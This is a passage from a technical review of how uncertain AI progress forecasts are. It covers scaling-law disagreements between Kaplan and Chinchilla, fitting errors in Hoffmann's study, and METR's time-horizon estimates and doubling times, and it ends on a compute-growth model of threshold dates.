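Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the lists of numbers that a model works with. Pearce and Song found that total size and size without embeddings are related approximately by

$$N_{\text{total}}=N+\omega N^{1/3}$$

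where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for Hoffmann's models. In large models the embeddings hardly matter, so both ways of counting give the same exponent, about 0.51 with the corrected constants discussed below. In the smallest models nearly all the parameters are embeddings, and N grows as the cube of total size. If total size grows as C^0.51, then N grows as C^1.54 and compute counted without embeddings grows as C^2.03. The apparent exponent is the ratio of the two, about 0.76.

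Pearce and Song then simulated Hoffmann's formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, leaving out the embeddings. A power law fitted to the simulated data had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. The original studies had therefore largely described the same curve, but they counted parameters differently and covered different ranges of model size.

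Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how Kaplan counted parameters, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments the counting accounts for less than half. One reason for the difference is that Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began from the raw 0.88. Pearce and Song's models were also much smaller, so embeddings made up a larger share of their parameters. Porian and colleagues came close to the adjusted figure, getting 0.717, when they kept the tuned settings but restored Kaplan's parameter count and long warmup.

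### What a meta-regression could have found

Suppose four teams had published the four RefinedWeb exponents that Porian and colleagues found without matched decay: 0.835, 0.706, 0.602 and 0.497. A random-effects analysis would give an average of 0.66, a standard deviation between studies (τ) of about 0.14, and a 95% prediction interval from 0.15 to 1.17. The upper end makes little sense, because an exponent above 1 would mean training on less data as compute grows. The analysis would treat the differences as random, although each has a known cause.

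A meta-regression adds the known differences between studies as covariates:

$$y_i=\mu+\beta_1x_{i1}+\beta_2x_{i2}+\dots+u_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_{i1}$ could be 1 if study i counts the last layer and 0 if it does not, and $x_{i2}$ could record in the same way whether the study uses a suitable warmup. The between-study variance τ² is now the variance of $u_i$, the part that the covariates leave unexplained. In this example it would fall to zero whether or not the covariates were the real cause of the disagreement, because a regression with an intercept and three covariates can fit any four results exactly.

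The real literature had two main studies, which differed in their text, vocabulary, model design, range of sizes, warmup and tuning. A regression could have attributed the whole gap between their results to any of these differences. Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably guessed that the learning-rate schedule explained the gap, but this turned out to be mostly wrong. Researchers had to run experiments that changed one setting at a time to find the causes. Forecasters of threshold dates can test their own models this way, by rerunning them with another team's assumptions, but they cannot run such experiments on future events.

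The right correction depends on why two studies differ. If they count parameters differently, the results only need to be converted to the same count, and both can stand. A warmup that is too long is a mistake, so an analyst should use the corrected value instead of averaging the two results. The average of 0.73 and 0.50 is about 0.62, which is not the best exponent under either way of counting parameters.

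Some of the disagreement is still unexplained. The AI company DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, above the interval of 0.49 to 0.54 that Porian and colleagues found for the same dataset. DeepSeek attributed its higher figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on the same text more than once, but they did not test this.

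### How far a loss curve can extend

Forecasters depend more directly on how loss falls as compute grows. The two original studies also give different exponents for this relationship, but the exponents belong to different formulas, as Pearce and Song explain. Loss falls towards zero in Kaplan's formula and towards the floor E in Hoffmann's. Kaplan's exponent is 0.057, while Hoffmann's is 0.155 with the published constants and 0.178 with corrected ones.

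Suppose a model has a loss of 2.3 and its successor uses a thousand times more compute. Kaplan's formula multiplies the whole loss by 1000^−0.057, which gives 1.55. Hoffmann's formula, with the corrected exponent and a floor of 1.82, shrinks only the 0.48 above the floor and gives 1.96. Hoffmann's formula therefore predicts a smaller improvement despite its larger exponent, and Kaplan's prediction is below Hoffmann's floor.

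Data from small models would not have settled which formula to use. Pearce and Song generated losses from Hoffmann's formula and fitted Kaplan's formula to them over the range of small models. Kaplan's formula fitted well, with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. The two curves separate only at larger scales, where forecasters need them. Including a floor on the loss does not guarantee that studies will agree, since Porian and colleagues used one and found an exponent of about 0.1.

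### An interval that would need 600,000 experiments

The studies' own intervals can also be wrong. In Hoffmann's study, the interval for the formula method ran from 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that it missed the printed estimate of 0.46. It also did not overlap the interval from the training-curve method, although both methods used the same experiments.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula to the other 240. The exponent was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval of about 0.49 to 0.54, about 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching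 the published precision would take about 2,500 (50²) times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably carried out fewer than 500.

The cause was a fault in the fitting procedure. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total misfit, and stops when further steps make almost no difference. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best constants. When they refitted random subsets of the data to calculate the interval, each refit also stopped too early, close to where it had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

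This fault could have badly distorted a meta-analysis. If an analyst had treated the formula method and the training-curve method as independent studies and weighted each by the inverse of its variance, the faulty estimate would have received about 99.5% of the weight. With the corrected standard error, it would receive about 8%.

The correction removed a disagreement between Hoffmann's methods but revealed more uncertainty. Hoffmann's published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model with Chinchilla's compute, while Chinchilla had used 20. Besiroglu's constants imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, however, Besiroglu's constants are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Putting the five outliers back hardly changes the exponent but raises the standard error to 0.032.

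Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested whether the advice depends on the parameter counts used. They found that the counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those given by the usual formula for models of the stated shapes. They refitted the scaling law with three possible sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter with all three.

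Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponent α almost unchanged, because it only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. Adding the same number to every count changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, which changes the slope. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near 0.37, a, the exponent for the best model size, falls from about 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving out embeddings is an error of this kind, which helps to explain why it had such a large effect in Kaplan's study. Schaeffer and colleagues used Besiroglu's fitting code and trained no new models, so their result is evidence that the fit can survive miscounting, but not an independent replication.

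### What papers leave out

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's studies received unusual scrutiny because companies used them to plan expensive training runs. Most other scaling studies would be harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which gave a numerical scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their models or the underlying scores. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, the choice that caused much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann.

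Li and colleagues also fitted their own scaling laws, changing one choice at a time. They used Besiroglu's reconstructed data, Porian's training runs and a new set of models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they examined had some effect on the result, but the size of the effect varied widely:

- Training every model at one fixed learning rate, instead of finding the best rate for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.
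- Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.
- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large budgets was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.
- Changing how the fit penalised errors had a smaller effect, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range.
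- Replacing an exact count of operations with the approximation 6ND made no visible difference.

The results for 18 and 22 tokens per parameter are a serious problem for comparing studies. Each set of runs led to a recommendation within the range it covered, so a team that trains its models near the ratio it expects may find that ratio. A second team with the same expectation would then appear to confirm the result.

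The starting values of the fit could also mislead. When Li and colleagues fitted the reconstructed data starting from Hoffmann's published constants, they got almost the same constants back, but searching from a full grid of starting points found a better fit with different constants. A replication that starts from the original answer can therefore reproduce its error. But with Porian's data, most ways of choosing the starting values led to nearly the same scaling law.

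These tests used training runs of modest size. Porian and colleagues point out that larger models should be less affected by all three problems in Kaplan's study, since the last layer takes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and tuning matters less. But only 13 of the 51 papers in the survey trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, so most published scaling laws come from the range where such choices matter most.

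### From loss to task scores

The second link in a forecast, from loss or compute to task scores, is much less regular than the first, from compute to loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on this link and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes irregular patterns that others have found: some abilities appear suddenly at larger scales, some scores get worse as models grow, and some follow a U shape.

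Other results are more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Krajewski and colleagues, which found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, design and vocabulary, as long as the training text stayed the same.

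These findings are compatible with the 39%. A company that keeps its training data and methods fixed may be able to predict its next model's scores quite well. An outside forecaster comparing models from many companies can't hold those factors fixed, and two models with the same loss could have different abilities if their training text differed. Forecasting when any company will reach a threshold involves this harder case.

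Studies also reach different answers because they measure success differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how accuracy on 66 tasks would change as training continued or models grew. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which assume an S-shaped curve. An average error of 3.56 points can't be compared directly with a success rate of 39%, because they measure different things. An error of that size hardly matters if a task's accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, but if it rises from 25% to 30%, the error is most of the change, and a forecaster could easily get the trend wrong.

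Small errors in this link can also become large errors in compute. Suppose a forecaster expects models to pass a test once their loss is within 0.20 of the floor, but the true requirement is 0.18. With an exponent of 0.178, the required compute is higher by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.18}\right)^{1/0.178}\approx1.8$$

The floor itself is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the mistake in this example.

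Real test scores can also look more predictable than the underlying ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites a 2024 finding that extra training on the test tasks has this effect and introduces confounding effects of time. If newer models have had more of this training, rising scores may partly reflect better preparation for the test.

### What a shared protocol would settle

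A common protocol could remove several of these disagreements with little effort. Pearce and Song recommend that studies report total parameters and total compute, and include a floor on the loss when they fit it to compute. Li and colleagues offer a checklist that covers the formula, the training setup, the choice of data points and the fitting method. If teams also released the loss of every run, others could find a fault like the one in Hoffmann's study without estimating the losses from the colours on a chart.

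Porian and colleagues used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to search for good tuning settings, which is more compute than they used for one of their experiments with a fixed learning-rate schedule. They believe in hindsight that a search about one fourteenth as large would have been enough. Many academic groups could run a search of that size, and it would prevent poorly trained small models from distorting the curve.

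Standard reporting would do less to resolve differences that come from the training text, such as the one between Porian and DeepSeek. For those, teams would have to exchange datasets and train the same models on each. A protocol also could not show how far beyond the data a curve will hold, or make an irregular task predictable. It could, however, require forecasters to choose their tasks in advance, so that they do not report only the ones with smooth trends.

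A shared protocol can also lead studies to agree on a wrong answer. Using Kaplan's settings, Porian and colleagues found exponents of 0.835 and 0.864 on two collections of text, with overlapping intervals. Two teams following those settings would have seen this as a successful replication, although both exponents were far too high. Teams could guard against this by publishing one analysis that follows the common protocol, so that readers can compare studies, and at least one other with different choices of warmup, model range and formula.

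## What the interval around a time-horizon forecast contains

METR releases the data and code for its time horizons, so both outsiders and its own staff have rerun the analysis with different choices. Their results show how much of the uncertainty METR's intervals include.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The later version 1.1 has 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. If no attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

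The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer records each pass or failure. METR then fits a logistic curve:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here t is the length of the task and p is the predicted chance of success. METR estimates two numbers for each AI model: h, the task length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

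METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It computes the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing at random from the existing data. METR draws families, some more than once and others not at all, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

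The bootstrap estimates how much the time horizon might change if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. Every draw uses the same logistic curve, the same human times and the same general kind of task, so the interval does not account for errors in any of these.

### Changing the analysis for one model

Even so, the intervals are wide. In METR's January 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. In a METR note that month, one of the method's main authors reported having "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

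METR's March 2026 note examines what the intervals leave out, mainly using Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

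Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. Such failures have almost no probability under the logistic curve, so the fit becomes flatter to accommodate them. A flatter curve lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% one, because the suite has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths. So when METR changed the short failures to passes, the 50% time horizon fell, even though the model's record had improved. METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, and the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and 2 for the 80% one.

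About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% time horizon by 5–10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, so a handful of tasks can change a time horizon substantially. Opus 4.6 passed four of them in 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

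The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, so passing them tends to inflate a model's time horizon. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, but the method is unreliable. Doubling the noise sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

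METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the results inside the intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It also concludes that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. For Opus 4.6, a factor of two in each direction would be about 6 to 24 hours. Each change in the table, made alone, gives an estimate inside that range, but the two corrections together give one just below it. The true interval for Opus 4.6 may be wider, because its time horizon is close to the upper end of the task suite.

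A bigger concern is that most of the alternatives METR tried lower the 50% time horizons of recent models, so the centre of the interval may be too high even if the interval contains every reasonable alternative.

Errors in the human task times can also bias time horizons upwards or downwards. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, which widened the time-horizon intervals by only 14%. But METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

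### Why the growth rate is more certain

A forecast depends on the growth rate as well as the latest time horizon, and many of these errors barely affect the growth rate. If METR chose unusually easy tasks, every model's time horizon would be too high. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's time horizon because such errors are highly correlated between models. They estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

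Shared error was a problem for the averages discussed earlier, but it mostly cancels here. If every time horizon is twice as high as it should be, the doubling time does not change, and the forecast date moves by one doubling, or about seven months. A tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

The choice of success curve also affects the trend less than it affects the results for single models. A METR employee commenting on the blog post *how to game the metr plot* wrote that many curves besides the logistic produce the same exponential growth. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

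Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out when models are compared. In January 2026 METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its time estimates for long tasks are too high, recent models look too strong relative to older ones, and growth looks faster than it was. If Opus 4.5's true time horizon was half the measured one and GPT-4's was correct, the time horizon doubled about 5.5 times between the two models instead of 6.5, and a doubling time of 131 days would become about 155. The same error would matter less in a trend that starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which had a time horizon of two seconds, because it would remove only one doubling out of 13.

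ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias that no one can test for with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

### Three doubling times from one dataset

The growth rate also depends on which years the forecaster includes. METR reports these doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where it gives them:

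| Models released | Version 1.0 of the tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 196-day figure for version 1.1 combines new measurements with old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. All of these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the time horizon of Opus 4.5 alone by 20% would increase the 131-day figure by about 5%.

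For version 1.1, the estimates for models released since 2019 and since 2024 both lie outside the interval for the estimate since 2023. But these are three specifications of one analysis, not independent studies. All three windows include the models released since 2024, and the windows since 2023 and 2024 use the same tasks and scores, so calculating a between-study variance from the three estimates would make no sense. Adding a fourth window, such as one that starts in 2022, would change that variance without any new measurements.

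More tasks would not close the gap either if growth did speed up. The forecaster has to decide which period the future will resemble, and the bootstrap does not inform that choice because every draw uses the same time window.

The choice of window affects the date more than the interval does. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to one working month, or 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach that length in January 2027, at 131 days in June 2027, and at 196 days in February 2028. The choice of window moves the date by 13 months, while the interval of 107 to 161 days covers only seven months, from March to October 2027. An error of a factor of two in the starting value would move the June date by about four months either way.

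The most recent window is arguably the most relevant, but it has the least data. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it covered only seven frontier models.

The scale could also distort the comparison. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to replace the straight-line link between the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

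METR's figures suggest that the time horizon grew faster after models had left the easy range. It doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Two comparisons between single models are weak evidence, especially when the longest tasks lack human timings, but they point to a real acceleration in ability rather than the appearance of one caused by fast growth through the easy range.

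### Four curves that fit equally well

All the doubling times above assume exponential growth. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 blog post, tested other growth curves on the version 1.1 data. Its model estimates each task's difficulty separately, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and lets ability follow one of four trends over time. A linear trend in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially. Under the quadratic trend and the fitted power law, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the saturating trend levels off.

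The four trends fit the past about equally well, but their dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month or 125 years differ widely. The table gives the mean dates and 95% intervals.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
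| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The law of total variance separates differences between the trends from uncertainty within each one. With equal weights on the three trends that produce a date, and a normal approximation to each interval, differences between the trends account for about 47% of the variance in the one-month date and about 62% in the 125-year date. The standard deviation grows from about 6 months to about 17 months.

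These dates are not directly comparable with METR's one-month date, because the post probably counts a month as about 730 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours. Its linear trend doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028. Projecting that trend back to December 2025 gives a time horizon of about 3.6 hours if a month is 730 hours, but only about 50 minutes if it is 167 hours. METR was measuring more than five hours at that time, so the calendar month is much more plausible. The linear trend would then reach 167 hours about nine months earlier, near the end of 2027.

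A METR researcher replied that the earlier data, back to GPT-2, would probably favour the linear trend or a power law that accelerates slightly. The post's author refitted the four curves to all the models, and they still fitted about equally well. But the older models produced a kink that a single smooth curve fitted poorly, so all four may be wrong. The author also warned that the intervals were too narrow because the statistical model treated human completion times as exact.

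The discussion showed a larger disagreement about the 80% time horizon. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, the post gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Part of this twentyfold range comes from a difference in definition, since a few very hard tasks lower the success rate on randomly picked tasks. On the linear trend, the change of definition moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030.

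### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the strongest case for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The curve's root mean squared error against the measured time horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

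Much of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so predicting twice GPT-2's actual two seconds counts about 50 times as much as missing GPT-5's time horizon by 10%. Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes, which makes the GPT-2 mistake negligible and gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fit. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

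They also proposed an explanation based on their second model, in which the time horizon depends on the quality of the underlying language model multiplied by the gains from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-shaped curve, and a series of such curves can look exponential until the last one flattens. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning, and expected a plateau unless another breakthrough followed.

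Their first curve soon proved too low. An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. Theirs was in mid-2025, when frontier models had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of around 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, although the interval around that estimate began at 110. It published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date of the preprint. Even with the combination of corrections in METR's March note that produces the lowest estimate, that model's time horizon is more than 300 minutes.

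*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this miss to argue that growth has to flatten eventually, but rarely just when someone fits a curve. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a statistical reason. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

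The failed forecast does not rule out a later plateau. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, and their claim that past data alone cannot settle the question is consistent with the four-curve comparison. *Position*, a version of their paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, still makes the stronger claim that the inflection point has already passed.

### The one-month extrapolation of 2025

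Kwa and colleagues used their trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper gives the limits of that interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion, but as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction. If the faster 2024–2025 trend continued instead, they expected AI to reach that horizon in about 2027.

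The sensitivity analysis went beyond the basic bootstrap by also resampling the AI models, trying different weights and fitting settings, and multiplying every task length by random noise. But according to its caption, the chart does not account for changes in the trend or for differences between the tasks and real work, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

If that means more than half of the total variance, the full 80% interval would be at least 2.8 years wide instead of two, assuming the errors are roughly normal and independent.

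Astral Codex Ten offers a crude way to estimate the chance that a trend will change. With no other knowledge, it suggests assuming that a trend that is *a* years old continues for at least another *x* years with probability *a*/(*a* + *x*). The time-horizon trend was about six years old in 2025 and had to last about four more to reach mid-2029, so this rule gives about a 40% chance of a change before then. The change could be in either direction. Kwa and colleagues thought that using AI to do AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on compute could slow it.

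Real work could differ from the test tasks by more than the interval allows. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A project that takes a maintainer one month might therefore take a contractor 5 to 18 months. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach it 16 to 28 months after reaching the original one-month threshold. According to METR's January 2026 note, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap would add three to four years if the horizons grew at the same rate.

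Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. He reports that the 80% time horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence matters because it concerns actual work, although it covers one company over four months. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, so the findings conflict if the gap Naam describes persists.

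Later measurements suggest that mid-2029 was too late for METR's own kind of task, but the size of the error depends on the analysis. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025 on version 1.1. At 207 days per doubling, the frontier would have reached 12 hours around the end of September 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, almost eight months early. If its true time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, as the private tasks and noise correction suggest, its release almost exactly matched that trend. Uncertainty about one model's time horizon can therefore affect how much acceleration a forecaster sees, especially over a short period.

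### What longer tasks could settle

METR has since run out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models reliably. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A plateau or an acceleration above that level would have been difficult to see.

In November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were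 weaker where the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding more long tasks should narrow the interval around each new model's time horizon. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Narrowing the interval further, from a factor of two to a factor of 1.4, would take about four times as many task families of the relevant length. New tasks can also change the trend, as the revision to version 1.1 did.

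Timing people on long tasks would test whether METR has overestimated how long those tasks take, and so whether growth really sped up in 2025. Testing models on open-ended tasks would show how far progress on automatically scored tasks carries over to other work. If the two kinds of task show different growth rates, a forecaster will need a separate trend for each, and a narrow interval around one trend will be little guide to the other.

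New measurements could also eventually separate some of the rival curves. In November 2027, the quadratic trend in the blog post reaches one month, while the linear trend reaches about a fifth of that. An interval extending a factor of two each way is narrow enough to distinguish them, but only if the suite includes tasks of several hundred hours. Timing three people on one 700-hour task would take 2,100 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts used in the 2025 paper, which took 2,529 hours.

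## From growth in compute to the date a threshold is crossed

Unlike a time-horizon trend, a forecast based on compute separates compute growth from algorithmic progress. Readers can therefore see how much each adds to the uncertainty in a date, and how much of that uncertainty comes from differences between studies.

### Dividing a distance by a growth rate

Suppose an AI system will reach a threshold when effective compute is D orders of magnitude (OOM) above today's level, and effective compute grows by g OOM a year. The wait is

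$$T=\frac{D}{g}$$

The rate g is the sum of the growth in training compute and the rate of algorithmic progress, both in OOM per year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.70 OOM. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance sixfold each year, they add 0.78 OOM. Then g is 1.48 OOM per year, and a threshold six OOM away would be crossed in 4.1 years.

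A published growth rate can hide choices that change the forecast date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold growth in effective compute, which puts the same threshold six years away. It gets this figure by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding 11.25 down to be conservative. The paper also cites an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress, which would put the threshold 4.4 years away.

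When the errors in D and g are small and independent, the squares of their relative sizes add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)\approx T^2\left[\left(\frac{\sigma_D}{D}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_g}{g}\right)^2\right]$$

For example, if D is 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and g is 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.43, the relative errors are 17% and 29%. The standard deviation of the wait is then about 1.4 years, and uncertainty in the growth rate accounts for three quarters of the variance.

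The errors in D and g can be correlated, for example when a forecaster uses the same uncertain number to estimate both. The bracket then needs a further term, $-2\rho\,(\sigma_D/D)(\sigma_g/g)$, where ρ is the correlation. A positive correlation makes the date more certain, because an overestimated distance tends to come with an overestimated growth rate and the two errors partly cancel.

### Why the errors are larger on the late side

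At the central growth rate of 1.48 OOM a year, compute takes 4.1 years to grow by six OOM. The wait falls to 3.0 years if growth is 0.5 OOM a year faster and rises to 6.1 if it is 0.5 slower, so the same error in growth makes the date about one year earlier or two years later. The effect is much stronger at lower growth rates, since the wait would be 12 years at 0.5 OOM a year and 60 years at 0.1.

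This can leave the average wait without a finite value. If g has some probability density at zero, the chance that it falls in a narrow band near zero is proportional to the band's width, while the wait is proportional to 1/g. The average therefore includes the integral of 1/g down to zero, which is infinite. A normal distribution always has some density at zero. With a mean of 1.48 and a standard deviation of 0.43, growth would be negative only about once in 3,000 draws, but the density at zero still makes the mean wait infinite. The average in a simulation might look sensible for thousands of draws and then jump when one lands close to zero. The variance formula gives a finite answer only because it replaces the curve 1/g with a straight line.

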